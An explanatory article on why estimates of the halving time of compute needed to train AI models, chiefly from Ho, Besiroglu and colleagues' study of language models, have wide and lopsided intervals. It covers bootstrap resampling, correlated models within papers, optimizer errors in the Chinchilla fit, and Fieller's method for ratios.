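# Why estimates of AI efficiency halving times have wide intervals, and how far they depend on model specification

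## What is a halving time for required compute, and how is it estimated?

The halving time for required compute is the time in which better algorithms halve the computation needed to train an AI model to a fixed level of performance. With a halving time of eight months, a developer who trained a model in January could train an equally good one in September with half the computation. The halving time measures progress from better algorithms separately from progress that comes from paying for larger training runs. It matters for forecasts because if required compute falls fast, as Anson Ho argues in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, laboratories reach a given capability sooner, and developers with less money can copy it soon afterwards.

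*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Epoch AI, gives the best-known estimate for language models, the systems behind chatbots. It puts the halving time at about eight months, with a wide interval that was 5 to 14 months in the paper's first version and grew to 2 to 22 months in its second.

### Fixed performance, falling cost

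Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with decimal places. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute different networks needed to reach the same accuracy. They used the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, which in their own training run put the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of the pictures in a standard test called ImageNet. They then trained newer networks from scratch and counted the operations each one needed to reach that score. The most efficient network of 2019 needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, which they report as a doubling of efficiency every 16 months.

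Hernandez and Brown counted operations rather than dollars because the price of training also reflects faster chips, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of the hardware. For another accuracy target, the operation count had fallen about tenfold, while the price of a training run in a public contest had fallen 184-fold. Even the operation count depends on judgement calls. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its training had stopped there, they would have calculated a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one.

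For many tasks, nobody can afford to retrain old systems at the scale needed to match new ones. Hernandez and Brown suggested instead fitting an equation that relates performance to scale, then using it to calculate how much compute an older method would have needed. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) built such a statistical model for image classification and estimated that required compute halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Ho and colleagues applied their method to language models.

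### Size, data and loss

A language model predicts the next token of a text, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and N is how many of them it has. D is the amount of training data, in tokens. A standard approximation links both to training compute C:

C ≈ 6ND

For each token, training runs the model forward to make a prediction and then backward to work out how to correct each parameter. The factor of 6 covers both passes, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains. Training Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, took an estimated 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

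Performance here means cross-entropy loss, written L. To calculate it, a researcher gives the model a text, notes the probability it assigned to each token that came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports the loss in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

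Papers on language models usually report perplexity instead, which is e^L. A loss of 3 nats is a perplexity of about 20, which means the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower values are better for both loss and perplexity.

### The scaling law

A scaling law predicts loss from size and data. The one that Ho and colleagues start from comes from the Chinchilla project. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this equation to the losses:

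L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal model would have because natural text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these two penalties, and the scaling exponents α and β set how fast they shrink. Doubling N multiplies the parameter penalty by 2^(−α), so with a small exponent each doubling reduces the penalty only slightly. Increasing only one of N and D can reduce the loss only so far. If a developer keeps enlarging the model without adding data, the loss levels off at E + B/D^β.

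The equation does not include a model's date, so it predicts the same loss for any two models with the same N and D. That is reasonable for one laboratory's runs with one set of methods, but not for a decade of models from hundreds of papers.

### Adding the calendar

Ho and colleagues bring in the date by supposing that better algorithms act like extra parameters and extra data. They define effective parameters and effective data as

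N_eff = N · e^(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D · e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

where Y is the publication date in years, fractions included, and Y₀ is a reference year. The rates α′ and β′ describe how fast algorithms improve. Putting N_eff and D_eff into the scaling law in place of N and D gives the augmented scaling law:

L = E + (A/N^α_param) · e^(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β_data) · e^(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

The exponents are now called α_param and β_data to distinguish them from the time-trend coefficients, which are α_year = α′ × α_param and β_year = β′ × β_data. Each penalty still shrinks with scale, but it now also shrinks by a constant percentage per year at fixed scale.

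The time trends capture any fall in loss associated with publication date after the equation accounts for N and D. This includes the effects of new architectures and better training methods, but also of cleaner training text, and Ho and colleagues state that their model cannot separate better data from better use of data. They leave out gains that come after the main training phase, such as prompting a finished model to reason step by step. The equation also assumes that all models published on the same day are equally advanced. Ho, writing later for Epoch AI, called that assumption clearly false, since some laboratories have better methods than others.

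The equation used for the main results sets E to zero, because the data give only an imprecise estimate of it. Each benchmark has its own A and B, but all benchmarks share the exponents and the time trends. That leaves ten coefficients to estimate.

### The 231 models

Unlike Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained their own models, Ho and colleagues mostly collected other people's results. They gathered data on over 400 language models from around 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. The equation requires each model's perplexity on a benchmark, publication date, number of parameters and training dataset size. Many papers omit at least one of these, and about 231 models had all four. These models date from 2012 to 2023, and their training compute spans more than eight orders of magnitude.

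The perplexities come from three benchmarks that researchers used for most of that period. Penn Treebank consists of Wall Street Journal articles, with 929,000 words for training. Its usual form has no capitals or punctuation, and a placeholder replaces every word outside the 10,000 most frequent. Merity and colleagues, in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (2016), thought this made it a poor test because rare words, such as names, matter in practice. They built WikiText from Wikipedia articles instead. WikiText-2 is more than twice the size of Penn Treebank. WikiText-103 has 103 million training words and a vocabulary of 267,000, according to *Advancing State of the Art in Language Modeling* (2023), and shares its test articles with WikiText-2. A perplexity of 20 on Penn Treebank is therefore not equivalent to a perplexity of 20 on WikiText-103, which is a good reason to use a separate constant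 for each benchmark.

Ho and colleagues excluded models that they expected to scale differently, including those that look up text while running and those that learn from a larger "teacher" model. They also kept at most three models per paper, so that a dozen near-identical models from one paper would not count as a dozen independent observations. This removed roughly 50 more models according to the main text, or 35 according to the appendix, and left between 180 and 200.

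This sample is fairly small for estimating ten coefficients, and it is uneven. Data are sparse before 2017. Of the models with known training compute, around 80% used between about 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Chinchilla used more than 50 times the upper end of that range.

### From coefficients to months

Once the fit has produced the four coefficients, the halving time takes a few lines of algebra. Begin with data. After t years, effective data is D · e^((β_year/β_data)t) if D itself stays the same. It has doubled when the exponential equals 2, and taking logarithms gives the doubling time

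T_D = (β_data/β_year) · ln 2

The same steps for parameters give

T_N = (α_param/α_year) · ln 2

Compute is proportional to N times D, and when two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Effective parameters grow at the rate α_year/α_param per year and effective data at β_year/β_data, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two. Each doubling time is ln 2 divided by a growth rate, hence

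1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

T_C is both the doubling time of effective compute and the halving time of required compute. A later developer can reach the old loss by keeping N_eff and D_eff at their old values while the actual N and D shrink at those growth rates. Required compute, 6ND, then halves every T_C.

The coefficients published in March 2024 were α_year = 0.004, α_param = 0.068, β_year = 0.036 and β_data = 0.040. The halving time for parameters is T_N = (0.068/0.004) × 0.693, or about 11.8 years. The halving time for data is T_D = (0.040/0.036) × 0.693, or about 0.77 years (a little over nine months). Adding the reciprocals gives 1/T_C = 0.085 + 1.298 = 1.383 per year, so T_C is 0.72 years, or about 8.7 months.

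These small coefficients can produce a fast rate because increasing scale also reduces the loss very little in this fit. Doubling the training data cuts the data penalty by 2.7%, while one year of the time trend cuts it by 3.5%. A year of progress thus equals about 1.3 doublings of data, even though the loss hardly changes. The halving time depends on the ratio between the trend and the exponent, so an error in either changes it.

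In December 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues published a revised version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* with new coefficients at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The same arithmetic applies to the old and new coefficients.

| | March 2024 version | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| α_year | 0.004 | −0.001 |
| α_param | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| β_year | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| β_data | 0.040 | 0.030 |
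| Growth rate of effective parameters, per year | 0.059 | −0.012 |
| Growth rate of effective data, per year | 0.900 | 1.267 |
| Growth rate of effective compute, per year | 0.959 | 1.255 |
| Halving time from these coefficients | 8.7 months | 6.6 months |
| Median halving time reported in the paper | 8.4 months | 6.1 months |

The reported medians differ slightly from the worked values because they summarize many refits of the equation to resampled data. In both versions, nearly all the measured progress comes from the data term. Ho has since warned against drawing strong conclusions from that split, because small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse it. The overall compute estimate was much more stable.

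The uncertainty does not come from the formula's algebra, which Ho and colleagues also checked by a longer route. They calculated how much the loss falls when a developer doubles the compute budget and divides it optimally between parameters and data, then estimated how long algorithmic progress takes to produce the same fall. The median was 8.6 months in the March version and 6.1 months in the conference version.

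### Halving times as yearly factors

Many writers state the same quantity as a factor per year. If the halving time is T months, required compute falls each year by a factor of

2^(12/T)

If the halving time is eight months, the required compute falls by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post of February 2026, converts yearly factors into halving times: a factor of 4 becomes six months, and a factor of 3 becomes seven and a half.

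A shorter halving time means required compute falls by a larger factor each year. A halving time of 5 months is a factor of 5.3 a year, and one of 14 months is a factor of 1.8. The range of 2 to 22 months likewise converts to yearly factors of 64 to 1.5. Epoch AI lists the study's result as a factor of 3 a year, with a range of 1.5 to 64. Its table labels that range a 95% interval, though the numbers match the 90% interval in the conference version.

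Yearly factors make it easy to combine algorithmic progress with growth in physical compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the physical compute used to train leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. If efficiency still improved by a factor of 2.8 a year, effective compute would grow by a factor of about 14 a year.

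For 2014 to 2023, Ho and colleagues multiply a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms by a roughly million-fold growth in physical compute to get a combined increase of about 22 billion-fold. They caution that they do not directly observe an efficiency gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data.

### Intervals and specifications

A confidence interval is a range that accounts for chance variation in the sample. If a somewhat different set of papers had reported perplexities, the estimated coefficients would have been somewhat different, and so would the halving time. If its assumptions hold, a method for making 95% intervals would capture the true value in 95% of such repetitions. Ho and colleagues approximate the repetitions with a bootstrap, refitting the equation to random resamples of their data.

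One of those assumptions is the equation. A specification is one complete set of choices about the equation, its variables, the data included and the fitting method. Specifications can differ, for example, in whether each benchmark has its own rate of progress or all benchmarks share one. Ho and colleagues compared 90 specifications, combining 15 equations with six strengths of regularization, a penalty that keeps coefficients from growing large on limited data. They scored each by cross-validation, which meant fitting the equation to all but one language model, predicting the loss of the one left out, and repeating this for every language model. Their preferred equation, which they number model 7, has separate constants for each benchmark but shared exponents and trends. Its predictions for the left-out language models reach an R² of about 0.91, where 1 would be perfect.

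The two headline results come from two versions of one study; the first uses only the preferred model, while the second pools results across several equations. The March 2024 headline of 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14, is rounded from 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3. The conference headline of 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22, is rounded from 7.5 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5. Ho and colleagues calculated this pooled result after correcting errors in the data and changing their pooling method. The preferred model alone now gives 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3.

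The change in confidence level makes the widening look smaller than it is, because a 90% interval is narrower than a 95% interval from the same estimates. At 95%, the pooled range in the conference version is 0.9 to 24.6 months.

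## What does a bootstrap interval measure, and what does it leave out?

For their bootstrap, Ho and colleagues treat their own sample of language models as a stand-in for the wider population of papers and draw new samples from it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw models at random from the dataset, with replacement, until the resample is as large as the original.
2. Fit the augmented scaling law to the resample, which gives a new set of ten coefficients.
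3. Calculate a halving time from the two scaling exponents and the two time trends.
4. Repeat the process. For their main estimate, Ho and colleagues did so 100 times.
5. Sort the 100 halving times and read off percentiles. The 50th is the median, the 2.5th and 97.5th bound a 95% interval, and the 5th and 95th bound a 90% interval.

Because the bootstrap draws models with replacement, the same model can appear more than once in a resample. With about 190 models, each resample leaves out roughly 37% of them and includes others two or three times. If the estimated halving time depends heavily on a few unusual models, it changes a lot depending on whether a resample includes them, which makes the interval wide.

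Each halving time is calculated from coefficients fitted to the same resample, and their errors partly cancel. In the March 2024 fit, neither time trend was clearly different from zero. The 95% interval was −0.058 to 0.032 for α_year and −0.002 to 0.080 for β_year. But resamples with a low α_year tended to have a high β_year, so the fit constrained the halving time for compute much more tightly than the halving time for parameters or for data. Combining the ends of the two separate intervals would pair values that rarely occur together.

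### Sampling error and the errors that survive resampling

The spread of the refits measures sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from having this set of papers rather than another. It also reflects random errors, such as a misstated parameter count or a test on slightly different text, because these scatter the data points more widely around the curve and make the refits vary more.

Resampling does not remove specification error because every refit uses the same equation. Suppose efficiency improved slowly until 2017 and quickly afterwards. An equation with a single constant rate would fit an average of the two rates in every resample. The interval would measure uncertainty about that average and could be narrow even if that average was wrong for both periods. The pooled interval of 2 to 22 months accounts for some specification error because it combines refits of several equations.

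Systematic measurement error also carries over into every resample. Researchers test their models in slightly different ways, and Ho and colleagues often could not verify the details. In one case, undoing the word-level formatting of WikiText-103 before the test improved perplexity by about 10%. Random variation in these choices between papers adds noise and widens the interval. But if researchers adopted more favourable choices over time, the time-trend terms absorb the improvement, and the estimated halving time is too short in every resample.

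Ho and colleagues doubt that changes in testing practice undermine their result. Their estimates imply that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, which seems to them far more than such changes could explain in a year. This is a good argument that testing changes don't explain the whole trend, but they could still bias the estimate. If a tenth of the measured trend came from easier testing, a measured halving time of 8 months would correspond to a true one of about 8.9 months, and the bootstrap interval would not reflect the difference.

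More data would not fix either problem. Four times as many independent papers would roughly halve the sampling error, but the interval would narrow around the wrong value.

When Ho and colleagues corrected the dataset for the conference version, the preferred model's median estimate fell from 8.4 to 6.1 months. They note that the results stayed well within the earlier uncertainty ranges. This supports the width of the original interval, but resampling the uncorrected data could not have shown which way the correction would go.

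### The noise from using only 100 resamples

A hundred resamples are enough for a reasonable median but leave very few draws in the tails. Imagine running the bootstrap millions of times to find its exact 2.5th percentile. In a run of only 100, the number of halving times below that point is random. It follows a binomial distribution, with a mean of 100 × 0.025 = 2.5 and a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.025 × 0.975) ≈ 1.6

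About 8% of such runs would have no halving times below the true 2.5th percentile, and about 11% would have five or more. The lower bound a researcher reads off therefore tends to lie between the 1st and 4th percentiles of the full distribution. The upper bound is similarly imprecise, and its error in months can be larger because the longest halving times are further apart.

With 1,000 resamples, an average of 25 would fall below the 2.5th percentile, with a standard deviation of 4.9, so the lower bound would usually lie between the 2nd and 3rd percentiles. Ho and colleagues ran 1,000 resamples for a plot of the two time trends, so computing time was probably not a serious obstacle. The 90% intervals in the conference version are a little steadier than 95% intervals would be, because on average five of the 100 resamples lie beyond each end instead of 2.5.

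In the conference version, Ho and colleagues give the lower 95% bound of the preferred model as 2.4 months in a footnote and 2.6 months in a table. Resampling noise may explain the difference, but a fresh set of 100 draws would normally also change the median and the upper bound, which are the same in both places (6.1 and 14.8 months). The difference may instead be a typing error.

More resamples would make the interval's endpoints more stable from one run to the next. They would not make the interval systematically narrower, because its width depends on how many models the dataset contains and how much they scatter.

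### Several models from one paper

The simple bootstrap resamples language models as if they were independent, but models from the same paper usually share authors, code, training text, a tokenizer and a testing method. If a paper's text preparation happens to lower perplexity, all its models will lie below the fitted curve. The initial dataset included 14 models from the paper on OPT, a family of language models from Meta. Drawing them one by one treats them as 14 independent pieces of evidence, which makes the interval too narrow.

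A standard formula gives an idea of the size of the problem. When researchers estimate an average, n observations with a correlation of ρ between each pair are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The correlation that Ho and colleagues estimate between models from the same paper is about 0.45. At that value, 14 models are worth about two independent ones, and three are worth about 1.6. The time trends are especially exposed, because models from one paper normally share a publication date, so only comparisons between papers are informative about change over time. The scaling exponents suffer less. An error common to a paper's small and large models largely cancels when the fit compares them with each other.

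The main analysis includes at most three models per paper, which only partly addresses the correlation between models from the same paper. The simple bootstrap still draws these correlated models separately.

Ho and colleagues also tried a method that keeps all the models and estimates how correlated the errors are within a paper. An ordinary fit minimizes the squared gaps between predicted and actual losses. Their method instead maximizes a likelihood in which those gaps have a correlation of ρ within a paper and zero between papers, and it estimates ρ together with the other coefficients. If ten models from one paper all miss the curve by the same amount, the likelihood gives the shared miss much less weight than ten independent misses. Ho and colleagues then used a clustered bootstrap, which resamples whole papers, with all their models, instead of single models.

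| Treatment of models from the same paper | March 2024 version, median and 95% interval | Conference version, median and 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| At most three per paper, simple bootstrap | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 months (3.3 to 11.3) |
| Within-paper correlation, clustered bootstrap | 8.1 months (2.9 to 13.8) | 4.5 months (1.5 to 9.9) |

Ho and colleagues call the two approaches consistent and the correlation "not very strong". The intervals overlap, and the upper bounds are close. But the conference median drops by a quarter, and the lower bounds shift by a large proportion. A halving time of 3.3 months means required compute falls by a factor of 12 a year, whereas 1.5 months means a factor of 256. So the clustered results support the upper end of the published interval much better than the lower end.

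### When distant fits are almost equally good

Each refit also requires a search, because the scaling law is nonlinear and no formula gives the best coefficients directly. An optimizer starts from a guess and adjusts the coefficients until it can no longer improve the fit. If several sets of coefficients each fit better than any similar set, the optimizer can stop at one that isn't the best overall, and a slightly different dataset can change which one is best.

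In Erdil and Besiroglu's study of 124 image classifiers, the likelihood often had several maxima that were far apart but fitted the data about equally well. In 2 to 5% of the resamples, depending on the equation, a different maximum was highest and the coefficients jumped to distant values. A few such jumps greatly inflate a standard error, because it depends on squared distances from the mean. Percentiles are less sensitive as long as the jumps in each direction are rarer than the share of resamples cut off at that end, which is 2.5% for a 95% interval. The bound therefore stays roughly in place if 2% of the resamples jump in one direction, but moves to the distant cluster if 5% do.

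The usual shortcut for estimating a standard error uses the curvature of the likelihood around the best fit. This was no better, because it reflects only one of the likelihood's peaks, and Erdil and Besiroglu found the results unreliable and inconsistent.

Priors, which are assumptions about plausible coefficient values made before seeing the data, stabilized the fit. Each coefficient had a normal prior centred on zero, with a variance chosen by cross-validation. This is equivalent to penalizing the squared coefficients when maximizing the likelihood. Without the priors, the coefficients for data scaling took unrealistic values in about 5% of the resamples. Adding the priors resolved the problem of multiple optima.

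Priors and penalties can narrow an interval because they draw every refit towards the same point. In the simplest case, an unpenalized estimate x has a sampling variance of s², and the prior has a mean of zero and a variance of τ². The penalized estimate is then

x · τ² / (τ² + s²)

The penalty shrinks the spread across resamples by the same factor as the estimate. Suppose the true value is 0.3 and both s and τ are 0.1. The unpenalized estimates centre on 0.3, and 95% of them lie between about 0.1 and 0.5. The penalized estimates centre on 0.15, and 95% of them lie between about 0.05 and 0.25. This second interval is half as wide but misses the true value, because bootstrapping the penalized fit measures how much the estimates vary, not how far the penalty has shifted them.

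The vision study is far from this extreme. Its priors for the scaling exponents and time trends have a variance of 0.09, while the largest standard error among those coefficients is 0.045. By the formula above, the prior shrinks even the coefficient with that standard error by only about 2%. It mainly prevents extreme fits that would otherwise lie in the tails. This seems a sensible use of a prior, but it makes the interval of 4 to 25 months depend partly on a judgement about which values are realistic.

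Ho and colleagues penalize the absolute size of the coefficients instead of their squares, which can push weakly supported coefficients to zero. In the conference version, two of the preferred model's four adjustments for differences between benchmarks are zero to three decimal places. Cross-validation gives little guidance on how strong the penalty should be, because the preferred model's average squared prediction error stays between 0.0468 and 0.0484 at all six strengths they tried. Resampling at one fixed strength leaves uncertainty about the right strength out of the interval.

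### The Chinchilla interval

A much-cited scaling-law interval was far too narrow because of the optimizer. Hoffmann and colleagues used their fit to calculate how a developer should divide a compute budget C between parameters and data. The best number of parameters in their equation grows in proportion to C^a, where a = β/(α + β), and they reported an interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate this result. Without the original data, they reconstructed 245 training runs from a published chart, reading model size and compute from each point's position and loss from its colour. They excluded five outliers and refitted the equation to 4,000 bootstrap resamples of the other 240 runs. The estimate of *a* was 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018, which corresponds to an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, some 50 times the reported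 width.

Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so making an interval 50 times narrower takes about 2,500 times as many observations. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval as narrow as the one Hoffmann and colleagues reported would require around 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

One of the original study's lead authors later confirmed that the cause was averaging the fitting errors over the data points instead of summing them. An optimizer typically stops when further steps bring too little improvement, and averaging made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller. The optimizer therefore stopped early in the original fit and again in each bootstrap refit. The refits agreed with one another because their coefficients had barely moved from their starting values.

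The point estimate was wrong as well. The original coefficients imply training on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla. For training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that their corrected fit was compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. The uncertainty also depends on which runs they include in the fit. Restoring the five outliers raised the standard error of a from 0.018 to 0.032.

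Reading loss from a colour scale is imprecise, so the reconstruction was open to doubt. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, removed that doubt by decoding 115 runs from the stored coordinates of a chart with loss on one axis. Their bootstrap interval for a was about 0.045 wide, more than 40 times the reported width. They also reproduced the narrow interval by starting each refit from the full-sample coefficients. This is compatible with the confirmed explanation, since an optimizer that starts at those coefficients and stops early will return values close to them.

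The halving-time intervals show no sign that the optimizer failed to converge, which would have made them implausibly narrow. But convergence does not remove all the ambiguity. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) built a search method that can prove how close a fit is to the best possible one, and applied it to four real sets of training runs. Chinchilla-style fits, each the best result from 3,125 starting points, had fitting errors between 2% and 180% above the minimum. Other coefficients fitted each dataset at least as well as the Chinchilla-style fit, yet differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they implied for a target loss. On synthetic data, even two fits within 1% of the optimum differed by a factor of 74.6.

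These comparisons extrapolate to as much as 300 times the largest training run in the data, which magnifies small differences between coefficients. A halving time does not require this extrapolation, but it is calculated from ratios of coefficients. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that the coefficients can vary widely among fits that are almost equally good. Ho and colleagues estimate ten coefficients instead of five, from models that many teams trained and tested. Their bootstrap keeps one solution per resample, so it reflects the ambiguity in the coefficients only to the extent that the optimizer finds different solutions in different resamples.

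## Why are the intervals lopsided, and why do some include negative times?

A halving time is the reciprocal of a rate. If required compute halves h times a year, the halving time in months is

T = 12/h

The same error in the rate h changes the halving time T much more when progress is slow than when it is fast. Suppose researchers estimate 1.5 halvings a year, give or take 1. The central estimate of the halving time is then 8 months. At 2.5 halvings a year it would be 4.8 months, which is 3.2 months shorter, and at 0.5 it would be 24 months, which is 16 months longer.

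### The long tail in the vision study

The vision study by Erdil and Besiroglu is a simple case because its equation uses training compute directly, so the halving time depends on only two coefficients. One, α_compute, measures how much performance improves with the logarithm of compute, and the other, α_Year, measures how much it improves per year at fixed compute. Their estimates are 0.154 and 0.159, so

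T = ln 2 × 0.154/0.159 ≈ 0.67 years

or about 8.1 months. Across their bootstrap refits, the mean was 8.95 months and the 95% interval was 3.55 to 25.40 months. The upper bound is 17 months above the direct estimate, while the lower bound is less than 5 months below it. The interval for α_Year, 0.028 to 0.212, comes close to zero, and resamples with a small α_Year tend to produce the very long halving times.

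The long tail also explains why the mean can exceed the direct estimate. Rates of 0.5 and 2.5 halvings a year average 1.5, which is a halving time of 8 months, but the corresponding halving times, 24 and 4.8 months, average 14.4. Von Luxburg and Franz (2007) point out in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* that a ratio has no expected value if its numerator and denominator have normally distributed errors, because the denominator falls near zero too often for the average to converge. A hundred refits always have a mean, but one refit with almost no progress can move it by months, so the median is much safer.

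Erdil and Besiroglu also report the yearly rate α_Year/α_compute, as 100.96% with a 95% interval of 24.60% to 215.18%. This is a growth rate in natural-log units, so 100.96% means effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year rather than doubling. Converted to a halving time, the interval is 3.9 to 33.8 months, which does not match the published 3.55 to 25.40 months. The two intervals may come from different sets of refits. At the slow end, they differ by only 0.08 in the yearly rate but by more than 8 months in the halving time.

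### When progress may be zero

As progress slows toward zero, the halving time grows without limit. At 0.1 halvings a year it is 10 years, and at 0.01 it is 100 years. With no progress it is infinite, and if efficiency gets slightly worse over time, it becomes a large negative number. A halving time of −60 months means required compute doubles every 60 months.

Take five imaginary bootstrap refits:

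| Halvings per year | Halving time in months |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | −60 |
| 0.1 | 120 |
| 0.8 | 15 |
| 1.2 | 10 |
| 2.0 | 6 |

The first two refits are nearly the same, since both show almost no change from year to year. But when the refits are sorted by months, these two lie at opposite ends of the list −60, 6, 10, 15, 120. The refit that shows efficiency getting worse is next to the one with the fastest progress. A percentile interval cuts off both ends of this list, so it discards the refits closest to zero progress and keeps those with the fastest improvement or decline.

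Converting rates to halving times also shifts the median. The median rate is 0.8 halvings a year, or one every 15 months, but the median halving time is 10 months. Refits with negative halving times imply that efficiency got worse, but they sort below all the positive ones, so they pull the median down and make progress look faster.

This happened when Ho and colleagues tried to measure progress without the transformer, the 2017 neural-network design that became standard for language models. They had estimated that switching to it was equivalent to about a sevenfold increase in training compute. They refitted the equation using only models with other designs, which left roughly half the data. In the March 2024 version, the estimated halving time was 8.8 months, with a 95% interval of −30.6 to 34.8 months.

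Read as an ordinary range, this interval includes a halving time of zero, which would mean infinitely fast progress, and excludes an infinite halving time, which would mean no progress. Its endpoints correspond to −0.39 and 0.34 halvings a year. About 2.5% of the refits had rates between −0.39 and zero, and another 2.5% had rates between zero and 0.34. The other 95% had rates above 0.34 (faster progress) or below −0.39 (faster regress).

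Ho and colleagues call the result extremely noisy and not statistically significant. That conclusion holds, because at least 2.5% of the refits showed regress, so a 95% interval for the rate would include zero. Readers can't reconstruct that interval from the published bounds, because the bounds don't show how many refits had rates below −0.39. The median halving time of 8.8 months is also shorter than the median rate would imply.

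The conference version gives a 90% interval of −11.7 to 8.0 months for the same test. The official PDF prints the minus sign, and the bounds would be in the wrong order without it. About 90% of the refits had required compute either halving in under 8 months or doubling in under 11.7 months, so the upper bound does not mean that required compute halves at least every 8 months. A fit this unstable gives almost no information about progress before or without the transformer. In the same version, one definition of training data produces a negative lower bound even with all the designs included.

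### Two uncertain trends, one firmer rate

The preferred model avoids this problem because, although neither of its time trends is clearly different from zero, their errors partly cancel. If a resample yields a slower decline in the parameter penalty, a faster decline in the data penalty can produce almost the same losses. Take two pairs of values, both within the published intervals, and keep the scaling exponents at their March 2024 values of 0.068 and 0.040:

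- With α_year = −0.030 and β_year = 0.055, the halving time is 8.9 months.
- With α_year = 0.030 and β_year = 0.018, it is 9.3 months.

In the first pair, parameter efficiency gets worse and data efficiency improves quickly, while in the second both improve. The source of the progress differs between the pairs, but its total speed is almost the same.

If the errors in the two trends were independent, their standard errors of 0.021 for α_year and 0.023 for β_year would give a 95% interval of about −0.5 to 3.2 halvings a year, with the exponents fixed. The published interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months is equivalent to 0.84 to 2.67 halvings a year, which is half as wide and excludes zero. The negative correlation between the trends explains much of the difference, though the exponents also vary between resamples.

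To show the correlation, Ho and colleagues plotted both trends from 1,000 refits and drew the line α_year + β_year = 0. In the March version, 95.2% of the refits lie on its positive side, and in the conference version 94.9% do. They write that the halving time is always positive as a result, but the line is not exactly the boundary between positive and negative halving times. With positive exponents, the halving time is positive when

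α_year/α_param + β_year/β_data > 0

The plotted line weights the two trends equally, but this condition divides each trend by its exponent, which gives the data trend more weight because its exponent is smaller. For example, when α_year = −0.05 and β_year = 0.04, their sum is negative, but the halving time is positive, at about 31 months.

So the other 4.8% of refits need not have negative halving times, and most of them probably do not. The 2.5th percentile of the halving time was 4.5 months, but it would normally be negative if all of those refits had negative halving times, because negative values come first in the sorted list.

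### Fieller's method

Statisticians have a standard way to calculate intervals for ratios, which Fieller developed from 1932 onwards. It avoids dividing by an uncertain number. Let y and x be the estimated numerator and denominator, with standard errors s_y and s_x and covariance s_xy. If R is the true ratio, y − Rx differs from zero only by chance. Dividing it by its own standard error gives

t(R) = (y − Rx) / √(s_y² − 2R·s_xy + R²·s_x²)

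A 95% set contains every R for which t(R) lies between about −1.96 and 1.96. Solving for R means solving a quadratic inequality, and the solution can have three shapes:

- If the denominator is significantly different from zero, the set is an ordinary interval, usually a lopsided one.
- If the denominator could be zero but the data rule out that both quantities are zero, the set includes everything except a stretch in the middle.
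- If both could be zero together, the set includes every possible ratio.

The vision study's two coefficients each have a standard error of 0.045. If their errors are normal and independent, Fieller's method gives an interval of about 3.1 to 20.1 months. A common shortcut, which approximates the ratio by a straight line, gives a symmetric interval of 1.6 to 14.5 months. Fieller's interval is much closer to the bootstrap interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months. The two need not match exactly, because Erdil and Besiroglu found that their coefficients were skewed and depended on one another.

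An unbounded set is the correct answer when the denominator could be zero. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, describes a theorem by Gleser and Hwang that if the true denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero, the real confidence level of any method that always produces finite bounds can fall arbitrarily far below the stated one. This includes the ordinary percentile bootstrap, because the percentiles of a finite list of halving times are finite. Reporting a ratio only when its interval is bounded does not solve the problem, because the confidence level of the reported intervals can then be arbitrarily low. Franz recommends Hwang's version of the bootstrap, which resamples t(R) instead of the ratio and can therefore produce unbounded sets.

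Fieller's method is simpler for a halving time. Because the numerator in T = 12/h is a known constant, the method amounts to finding an interval for h and converting its endpoints. If the interval for h is −0.5 to 2.5 halvings a year, the data are compatible with any halving time of 4.8 months or more, with no progress, and with required compute doubling every 24 months or more slowly. They exclude only faster change in either direction, which a percentile interval in months would have kept.

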